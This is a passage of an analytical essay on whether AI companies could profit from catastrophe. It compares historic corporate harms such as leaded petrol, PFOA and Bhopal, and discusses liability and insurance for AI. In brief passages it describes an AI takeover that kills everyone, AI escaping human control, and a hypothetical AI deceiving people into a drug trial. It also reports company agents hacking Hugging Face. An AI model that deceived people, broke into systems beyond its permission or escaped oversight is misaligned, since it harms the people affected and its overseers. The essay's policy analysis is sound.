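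where C is what people consume and δ is the share of machines that wears out. Suppose that $100 of machines produce $35 of output a year and that $10 of the machines wear out. If people consume $15, the stock grows by 10 per cent. If they consume nothing, it grows by 25 per cent.

In a fully automated economy, feeding people slows growth. In one of the scenarios that Growiec and Prettner consider, an AI system whose goals don't include human welfare takes over and uses the output for something else, such as the paperclips in a well-known thought experiment. Everyone dies, but under the equation production can continue.

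But in that scenario the owners would die with everyone else. They gain from a machine economy only while they control it, and Growiec and Prettner expect them to lose control before long, because companies that kept slow human managers would lose to companies that let AI make their decisions. An owner who understood this would have a selfish reason to resist full automation, though competition might force him to automate anyway.

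*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their place. That assumption looks doubtful, because hundreds of millions of people without wages could still vote, and some could try to disrupt nearby data centres. Governments could also tax the machines' owners and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this, although they think redistribution would have to reach an unprecedented scale.

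A company could profit in a world where most people were poor or dead, but only if three conditions were met first. Machines would have to do nearly every job, including mining copper and mending power lines. Property rights would have to survive the anger of people who had lost their livelihoods. And the owners would have to keep control of their own systems. The 319,000 extra construction jobs at data centres show how much the AI industry still depends on human labour. If all three conditions were ever met, a company would no longer have a commercial reason to keep its former customers alive, though it would have no particular reason to kill them.

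### Power instead of sales

A company leader who used AI to seize control of a country, or of the world, would still need living subjects, so nearly all of the company's customers would survive and it could keep selling to them. The Underpants Gnome problem therefore doesn't apply to this possibility. Such a takeover could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity can permanently lose its prospects without dying out. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's example of a permanent and dystopian dictatorship.

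A person with $100 billion can already buy almost anything that is for sale, so another $100 billion would change little. They might still want to control a state, which money alone doesn't buy. *Making Sense of the Death Race* mentions the hope of becoming "god-kings of Earth" as one attraction of working for the company that wins the AI race, though it describes such explanations as overdone.

A leader may seek dictatorial power out of fear as well as ambition, to stop a rival from getting it first. OpenAI's founders discussed this danger in September 2017, when Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI was meant to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI means AI with general human abilities). Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. Sutskever shared that fear, but thought it would also be a bad idea to give Musk a position that would let him become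 a dictator. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Companies have taken political power, as the East India Company did in Bengal. But the Company needed tens of thousands of Indian soldiers to rule there, and soldiers can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

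Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments in general. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocrats have had to keep some popular support. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would weaken their need for that support, since they would no longer have to persuade so many people to obey.

For a company leader to gain power in this way, AI would have to be good enough to replace most of those people. The leader would also need personal control of it, without colleagues or the government finding out in time to stop him. Shareholders can't dismiss founders who control their company's votes, but those founders still depend on the engineers who train, test and guard the models. And the company would need to be so far ahead that no rival or government had comparable AI. Bales's own scenario assumes that no one gets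 such a lead and that governments and companies continue to limit each other's power. He still thinks a growing concentration of power could combine with other harms from AI to cause a catastrophe.

These conditions are hard to meet, and a leader who tried and failed would probably lose everything. But one who succeeded would gain enormously, and that gain wouldn't depend on any unusual economic theory, so I find this the most plausible way for someone in the AI industry to profit from a catastrophe. Shareholders could expect much less, because a dictator would have no need to pay dividends.

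### People who might not mind

Some people may care about something more than human survival. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Musk are said to have fallen out over this. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes a press account in which Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

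*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes this as a quarrel over whether human extinction was an acceptable result of AI. The quoted exchange doesn't quite show that, because Musk was the one predicting extinction. Another widely repeated line, which calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step", is attributed to Page but seems to be the physicist Max Tegmark's wording. Tegmark heard the two men argue and summarised Page's position in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to that summary, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free, so he may have been too optimistic about AI without being willing to see humanity die.

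Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, was clearer when he asked an audience to imagine that AI systems had taken over and killed everyone, and then asked, "is it so bad?" Musk's position has changed. In June 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Curiosity is also a motive, separate from profit.

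*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion article in AI Frontiers, argues that the greater danger comes from total utilitarians, who believe that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AI systems could be conscious and could turn each unit of electricity into far more happiness than a person can, a strict utilitarian might conclude that AI systems should have nearly all the resources. The article cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such beings get 99.99 per cent and humans keep 0.01 per cent. The article calls this a terrarium, though 0.01 per cent of our galaxy is about ten million stars.

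The article's only figures on how common these views are in AI companies come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. He estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and that about 5 per cent would accept it because they think AI would be fitter to survive. These are one man's estimates, and they cover AI professionals in general, so we can't infer from them what the people in charge believe.

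The rest of the evidence is mainly social ties. The article lists Anthropic staff linked by friendship, marriage or work to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. It says that people from the movement also hold leading alignment jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But many of them went into AI to prevent human extinction, and the article concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. The article also promotes a rival to utilitarianism that gives more weight to the people one is connected to.

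Utilitarians have good reasons of their own to keep humanity alive. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. If they don't, replacing people with them would leave a universe with no happiness in it and nobody to correct the mistake. Waiting a century to find out would be a very small loss by comparison.

Such beliefs could still matter even if nobody plots extinction. Suppose two executives both think a new model has a 1 per cent chance of leading to humanity's replacement by AI. Anna thinks a world without people would be worthless, while Ben thinks it would be 80 per cent as good as a human future. Ben therefore sees the possible loss as only a fifth as large as Anna does. If a benefit were just large enough for Anna to accept the 1 per cent risk, Ben would accept a 5 per cent risk for the same benefit.

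Pointing out that a catastrophe would kill a company's customers wouldn't change Ben's mind, because he isn't trying to profit from one. His beliefs would matter only if he held them sincerely, had enough authority to act on them, and faced a decision in which human survival conflicted with his other aims. Public evidence doesn't show that anyone running a frontier AI company meets all three conditions. The profit motive may even help here, because a company that sells to the public has good reason to avoid employing people who would welcome human extinction. Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI, posted such views on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked for the company.

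## How much harm have companies done to outsiders, and what stopped it?

Although hardly anyone in business wants strangers to die, several large companies have kept selling a product, or gone without a precaution, after scientists or their own staff warned them that people outside the company could get hurt. Five cases are especially well documented: leaded petrol, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, a chemical used to make Teflon, fossil fuels, and the gas leak at Bhopal in India.

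### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors found that a few grams of a lead compound in each gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Midgley later calculated that GM could make about $36 million a year by capturing a fifth of the American market and earning 3 cents a gallon. Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005) describes the warnings that reached the company before sales began in February 1923. A chemist who had worked with the compound for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether the compound might endanger the public, and Midgley replied that GM had considered the question very seriously, although nobody had done any experiments.

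The first victims were workers. In October 1924, five men died within a week at a New Jersey refinery where staff called the additive "loony gas" because it made people hallucinate. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. Midgley poured a liquid over his hands in front of reporters and sniffed a bottle of it for a minute. The government then released a reassuring study of animals that had breathed the exhaust, but GM had funded it and controlled when the results came out. Critics also noticed that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated.

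In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of chemists that no other known material could replace tetraethyl lead in preventing engine knock. But he had patented an anti-knock blend containing alcohol in 1920, according to Environmental History's *Timeline*. The Public Health Service decided in 1926 that diluted tetraethyl lead posed no immediate threat, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained it.

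In a 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Small doses of lead do damage without obvious symptoms. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that fairly low exposure reduced children's IQ.

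The lead industry helped to keep the evidence thin. It was the main funder of research on lead and could restrict what scientists published, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first American limits in the early 1970s, when both were young and new to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and that a delegation told the head of the EPA that people needed lead to grow. Critics warned that the rule endangered as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed.

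Leaded petrol might have lasted much longer if it hadn't ruined catalytic converters, which car makers needed to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. GM had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, so it no longer had a reason to defend the product. The EPA issued its health rule in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order forcing it to decide. The United States banned lead in petrol for cars in 1986, but 117 countries were still using it in 2002, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). (UNEP is the UN's environment programme.)

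*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. The estimate includes lead from every source, but petrol was the main one for most of the period. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of children in Shanghai with high blood lead fell from 58 to 26 per cent within a year after the city began removing lead from petrol in 1997.

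Deaths are harder to count. UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. At that rate, the fuel would have killed 20 million people in 17 years, which would make it a slow global catastrophe. But a 1985 EPA study cited by Type Investigations (2000) estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year. The world's population was about 20 times that of the United States, so the same death rate worldwide would mean up to 100,000 deaths a year. The true number is probably well above that, because the EPA counted only heart disease and later research has mostly raised estimates of lead's harm to the heart, but it is still unclear whether leaded petrol killed tens of millions.

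### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1928 Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to replace the gases then used in refrigerators, such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. Leaks of those gases sometimes killed whole families. CFCs don't burn and are safe to breathe in small amounts, which Midgley demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Nobody at the time had any reason to worry about the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

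In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said the theory was unproven but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Many Americans gave up CFC spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, and the government banned most of them in 1978. DuPont and its customers then formed an alliance to resist further limits. In the early 1980s the company largely stopped looking for substitutes for CFCs' other uses, because they would cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

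In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was falling by about 40 per cent every spring. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, and the following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence didn't justify a drastic cut. Later that month, nine days after a large scientific review found that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

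DuPont's defenders say it kept its promise once the evidence was good enough, while its critics say it had found a way to profit from a ban. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. The timing of the final announcement fits the defenders' account better, since the chairman would probably not have argued against deep cuts in early March if DuPont had already decided it wanted them. But DuPont would have found the promise much harder to keep if it had had nothing else to sell.

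Several teams have modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065, and the midday sun in a city such as Washington can burn skin in about five minutes. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues added the effect on plants and found that the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century, on top of the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions. Most of this extra warming comes from CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the rest comes from damaged plants absorbing less carbon.

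Damage on that scale to crops, forests and people could well have threatened civilisation. However, the models assume that governments would have done nothing for decades while the ozone layer disappeared, so they are better evidence of what CFCs could have done than of what would have happened.

The world was also lucky that the industry built its products around chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, said that if the industry had used bromine instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. Hardly anybody would have known the cause at that point.

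### DuPont and PFOA

In May 1984, while DuPont was still resisting limits on CFCs, its executives met to discuss PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon in West Virginia. PFOA is one of the PFAS, often called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what the executives knew and what each option was worth.

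By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that it builds up in human blood. In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit, but it didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains nearby and found PFOA in it.

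The executives could stop using PFOA, burn the waste in an incinerator, or carry on as before. They carried on, and DuPont went on to more than double production. Shapira and Zingales put these values on the choice, all discounted to 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from using PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the neighbours' health | at least $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
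| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers six diseases among the 70,000 people with the most contaminated water and leaves out all damage to the environment. Even so, it is about 20 times what the incinerator would have cost.

DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, but most of it came decades later. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984 at the 9.8 per cent discount rate that Shapira and Zingales use for penalties. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes sense only if the chance of having to pay is above about 19 per cent. Below that, a company that cared only about its shareholders would pollute, even if it knew the exact penalty.

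The $18.8 million figure seems to be based on the incinerator running forever. If it had closed in 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA, it would have cost about $15 million, and the break-even chance would have been about 15 per cent.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance of getting caught lower than that, because it took so much luck to catch them:

- A family of farmers whose cattle were dying had a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look.
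- A DuPont lawyer wrote candidly about PFOA in emails, not realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical check-ups before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent much of the settlement money on a health study of some 65,000 people.

If each of these had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6 per cent. This is the weakest part of the argument, because almost any chain of events looks unlikely afterwards, and DuPont might have been caught some other way. But their other evidence points to a low risk of detection too. In 1991 the EPA briefly offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had kept to themselves, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

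The documents don't prove that anyone chose to poison the neighbours. The memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Some executives may have believed this, since the memo left out important findings. But DuPont also avoided learning more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

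The lawsuits ended the pollution. When DuPont's supplier, 3M, decided to give up PFOA in the early 2000s, DuPont began making its own. DuPont stopped using the chemical in 2013, a year after independent scientists whom it had agreed to fund linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. By the time newspapers reported the story, the executives of the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned.

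### What Exxon knew about the climate

Exxon's scientists have warned its executives about possibly catastrophic global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the 16 temperature projections they found in company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) matched within the margin of error, or ten of 12 (83 per cent) if each graph or table is counted only once.

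On average, Exxon's projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists were predicting. Its scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

In 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the public that nobody yet had "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been making such predictions for about 20 years. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still publicly describing the main causes of climate change as uncertain.

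Two of the three researchers have given expert help to people suing oil companies, and ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. The forecasts themselves are easy to check, though. The effect of the company's statements is much harder to measure. Exxon published some of its projections in scientific journals, and Supran and colleagues found that academic and government scientists knew as much as Exxon did. DuPont's neighbours had needed the company's files to learn about the danger they faced, but governments didn't need Exxon's. The charge that Exxon helped to delay action is therefore more plausible than the charge that it hid the danger.

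Exxon made large profits from oil and gas in the meantime, including about $56 billion in 2022 alone. Its products account for roughly 3 per cent of historical industrial emissions. The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, and air pollution from burning fossil fuels already kills several million people a year. Nothing has ended this harm yet, although cheap solar power and batteries have begun to slow its growth.

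### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas, escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the factory. The factory was losing money, and its managers had cut costs. They had turned off the refrigeration unit for the chemical. The tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service, and the device meant to neutralise the gas was on standby. In 1982, American inspectors had warned of serious hazards at the factory.

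The official death toll from the Bhopal gas leak is a little over 5,000, and other estimates go above 20,000. More than half a million people were injured. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. Most outside investigators doubt this, and sabotage wouldn't explain why the safety equipment was off.

In 1989 the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had asked for and less than $900 for each person hurt. The settlement cost shareholders 43 cents a share, but the company still reported record earnings of $4.88 a share.

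The shortcut probably paid at DuPont, but a careful profit-seeker in Bhopal would have left the refrigeration on. By one widely repeated estimate, turning it off saved only about $70 a day, or $25,000 a year. Even with such a small settlement, that saving was worthwhile only if refrigeration reduced the yearly chance of disaster by less than 1 in 18,000. The managers were under pressure to cut that year's costs, and they probably never made the calculation.

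The disaster ended the factory's production at once. Both India and the United States passed new laws on dangerous chemicals in 1986.

### Why did some harms end sooner?

The cases differ in ways that help to explain how long each harm lasted:

| Case | Delay before harm | Could outsiders see it? | Proof of cause | Substitute or precaution | Firms involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Days for workers, decades for the public | Barely | Hard until the 1970s | Available but less profitable | A few additive makers, most refiners |
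| CFCs | Decades | Yes, with instruments | Strong within three years of the ozone hole's discovery | Available by about 1990 | A few large producers |
| PFOA | Years to decades | No | Needed a huge health study | Cheap incinerator | Two in this case |
| Fossil fuels | Decades | Gradually | Strong overall, hard for any one firm | Expensive until the 2010s | Thousands |
| Bhopal | Minutes | Yes | Easy | Very cheap | One |

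DuPont provides the best comparison because it made opposite choices about CFCs and PFOA within four years. Both did their harm slowly. But any government with the right instruments could measure ozone, while hardly anyone outside DuPont and 3M knew that PFOA existed. DuPont could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas the incinerator would only have cost it money. A treaty also bound DuPont's competitors, so the company could give up CFCs without losing the market to them.

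Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to a company's reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. The harm at Bhopal was immediate and concentrated, but fear of it didn't make the company keep the refrigeration on, because before the leak the disaster was only a possibility. Visible harm makes it easier to stop a company from repeating it, but doesn't help much with a disaster that happens once.

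Customers brought about only one of these changes, when Americans gave up spray cans. No company in the five cases stopped because deaths were leaving it with too few customers.

### Which of these features does AI share?

AI is most like PFOA in how much more the companies know than anyone else. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, when most outsiders can't test them. Outsiders are still better off than DuPont's neighbours were, because anybody can test a model once it is on sale. AI leaders have also said publicly that their technology might cause human extinction, whereas in 1994 DuPont numbered the copies of a memo about PFOA and shredded them afterwards.

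The delay before harm is probably shorter for AI companies than it was for DuPont. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the victim was easy to identify and OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. A shorter delay also makes penalties a stronger deterrent. At a discount rate of 9.8 per cent a year, a fine due in 33 years is worth less than a twentieth of its amount today, while one due in five years is worth more than three-fifths. The threat of lawsuits should therefore worry an AI company more than it worried DuPont, at least for harms it could afford to pay for.

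Slower harms from AI look more like the harm from leaded petrol. It is already hard to tell how many layoffs AI has caused, and a gradual loss of human control over the economy would be even harder to trace to any one product.

It is encouraging that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, just as a handful made most of the world's CFCs. The four biggest have all endorsed a slower pace. But DuPont could replace CFCs with another refrigerant, while a company that gives up a dangerous level of AI capability has nothing equivalent to sell, so its position is closer to Exxon's. The incinerator is a better comparison when the danger comes from a missing safeguard rather than the capability itself.

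The biggest difference is that people survived all five harms and could respond to them. Scientists found the ozone hole while most of the ozone was still there. The farmers in West Virginia went to court after losing their cattle. Shutting a factory also keeps it from adding to the harm, though what it has already released may still do damage. An AI system that had escaped human control might go on causing harm after its maker went bankrupt, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to file a lawsuit. That doesn't make such a disaster likely, but the kinds of responses that ended the older harms might come too late to stop it.

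### Are these cases typical?

Five episodes picked from the worst in business can't show how common such behaviour is, and Shapira and Zingales make no claim about that. They chose DuPont because it had an excellent reputation and seemed unlikely to behave this way. They also cite a survey in which 47 per cent of leading financial economists said that maximising profit does not do significant harm to outsiders, while 30 per cent said it does.

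The same industries have also done enormous good. Coal and oil powered much of the growth that helped more than double life expectancy since 1800, so a fair account of fossil fuels should include the people who would have died without them. CFCs made refrigerators safe enough for ordinary kitchens, and pesticides protect crops that people need.

But most of these benefits didn't depend on the conduct in question. DuPont could have run the incinerator for less than 2 per cent of the value of its PFOA profits, and people would still have had Teflon pans. Drivers could have had smooth engines without lead. The argument from benefits is strongest for fossil fuels, which had no cheap replacement for most of the period, but it only justifies selling oil and doesn't excuse misleading people about its effects.

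The sample can also leave out bad cases, because some never come to light. We know about PFOA because of Bilott and the emails. The 11,000 reports that companies sent to the EPA in 1991 suggest that many companies besides DuPont had been withholding information, though some of the reports must have described trivial risks.

State enterprises have done similar things without shareholders. Soviet officials knew from an accident in 1975 and tests in 1983 that the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. They didn't properly warn the operators, and in April 1986 the reactor exploded. About 30 people died within a few months, and a group of UN agencies later estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam and dozens of others collapsed in central China. Estimates of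 the deaths run from 26,000 to more than 200,000, all higher than the official toll at Bhopal, and the government kept the details secret for decades.

Sometimes companies and states did the harm together. Algeria was the last country in the world to make leaded petrol, and the state owned the refineries that made it. Innospec, the last big maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

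Profit isn't necessary for this kind of harm. Soviet officials had production targets and careers to protect, and like DuPont's executives, they controlled the information and expected others to bear most of the damage. But a private company at least faces a state that can punish it. Bilott could sue DuPont and read its emails, which nobody living near Chernobyl could have done to a Soviet ministry.

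## Can law hold companies back, and can companies weaken the law?

Lawsuits ended DuPont's use of PFOA, but only about thirty years after its executives chose to keep polluting. To prevent a disaster that can happen only once, the law has to change a company's decision before it launches the product. A company that cares only about money will go ahead if its gain is larger than the chance of disaster times what it would lose. Damages increase that loss, and compulsory insurance turns part of it into a yearly premium. If a product needs a licence, the company can't profit from it until an official agrees that it is safe enough.

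### Damages

An American who sues an AI company today will usually have to prove that it was negligent. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains why that is difficult in *Your AI Breaks It?*. When a driver runs somebody over, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI company had run the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model at all. A company that took the customary precautions might owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards could fail.

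Weil wants strict liability instead, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. An AI company under strict liability would have to count as a cost even the harm it could prevent only by keeping its model off the market.

Strict liability can't make a company pay more in damages than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe could leave no working courts, or nobody to sue. Weil says in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases like these.

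A reader of Weil's online summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, thought the prospect of bankruptcy would be enough of a deterrent, "at least, enough to prevent it happening a second time". Preventing a repeat would be a reasonable standard for most industries.

### Charging for the near miss

Weil's solution is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case shows that its system is misaligned and could have done far more harm. Weil would add punitive damages for that risk.

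Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company released the model. Suppose the model had a one in a million chance of causing extinction. Extinction would cause $3,400 trillion of harm even if we counted only American lives, as before, so N would be $3.4 billion.

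C_P is the victim's injury and C_T is all the ordinary harm the company should have expected. If her injury is worth $1 million and C_T is $100 million, she gets 1 per cent of N, or $34 million, on top of the $1 million for her injury.

In the last fraction, E_P measures how much the precautions that would have prevented her injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all the injuries. If E_P is half of E_A, she gets $17 million. Without this adjustment, a company could save money by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the chance of a catastrophe unchanged.

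If juries could apply the formula, a company would on average pay for all the danger it created, and it would pay while courts still existed. But the scheme needs many near misses for each catastrophe. If there are k near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do harm H, the company must pay H / k for each near miss. If the company can pay at most V, the largest catastrophe the scheme can cover is k × V.

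If a company can pay $400 billion, the scheme covers harm of up to $400 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. With only ten, it covers $4 trillion, which is less than the $5 trillion cyberattack in Dean Ball's example. Covering the deaths of all Americans, without counting anyone else, would require 8,500 near misses per catastrophe. Weil accepts that ten near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few.

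Nobody knows how many warning incidents would come before an AI catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was roughly the kind of case Weil has in mind, because the harm was limited, the victim was known, and OpenAI hadn't wanted it to happen. But a more capable system might behave well until it could do much greater damage.

The legal obstacles are also large. American courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and have never based them on harm that didn't occur. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, but the woman in the example would get 34 times hers. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Even then, a jury would have to estimate the chance of human extinction, which leading researchers disagree about.

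### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance can make people careful even when they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. In Steven Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 wouldn't do $2,000 worth of work to halve his 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of damage. Suppose the law makes him insure for the full $100,000. An insurer that can check his work will charge about $10,000 if he is careless and $5,000 if he is careful, so he does the work and ends up $3,000 better off than if he were careless.

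If the insurer can't check, it has to charge him the same price either way. He then has even less reason to be careful than he had without insurance, because he no longer risks his own $30,000.

Insurance also helps when companies underestimate the danger, because even a company that expects no disaster has to pay its premium. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the AI companies that get ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

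American nuclear power has worked this way since 1957, under the Price-Anderson Act. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how victims of an accident would get their money:

1. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
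3. A surcharge of 5 per cent can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to pay.

In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of insurance. That premium suggests that insurers put the chance of a full claim below about 1 in 450 a year.

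No American nuclear accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. The worst, Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million. But damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed $90 billion. If a similar accident struck three American reactors, the industry's liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, so it would pay for only about half the damage.

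The second layer also gives each owner a reason to care how other plants operate, because the owner may have to pay for their accidents. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Trout reports that the institute once got a utility's chief executive fired by taking ignored warnings to his board and the government.

Trout wants strict but capped liability for AI companies too, with compulsory insurance up to the cap. He argues that companies can't pay more than they have, so a cap set well above their worth is an improvement. He doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them scale back their activity. Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims.

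Their disagreement depends on whether doing less is harmful or beneficial. Engineers know how to build a safe reactor, so a country that builds fewer of them mostly loses clean electricity. But there may be no known way to make a particular AI model safe. The best precaution is then not to release it, and a cap gives the company less reason to hold it back.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would copy the second layer by making the leading AI companies share any damages that one of them couldn't pay, with the riskier companies paying more. But there are far fewer of these companies than reactors. Even if six of them could each pay $400 billion, doing so would ruin all six, and the $2.4 trillion total would cover less than half the damage in Ball's cyberattack.

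### Permission first

A licensing requirement works even if the disaster would leave no company to pay damages and no court to sue in. The company in the earlier example wouldn't pay $20 billion for a perfect safety test, because the test was worth only $9.5 billion to it. If the law bans untested products, the company gains nothing without the test and an average of $29.5 billion with it, so it pays the $20 billion.

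Because tests are imperfect, regulators sometimes approve harmful products and sometimes block or delay good ones. The public blames officials for a drug that kills people, but rarely notices the people who died waiting for a good one. Weil says that capped liability and detailed safety rules together "almost entirely stifled" nuclear power in America, although it has proved much safer than coal. If so, some people have died from coal smoke because regulators were too cautious about reactors.

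Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, puts liability first. He was responding to three scholars who think lawsuits should mostly fill the gaps until proper regulation arrives. But he would consider licensing AI the way drugs are licensed if near misses turned out to be rare. Licensing seems the best suited of these tools to preventing extinction, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on somebody paying afterwards. It also gives the most power to officials, whom companies can try to influence.

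### Stigler's theory of capture

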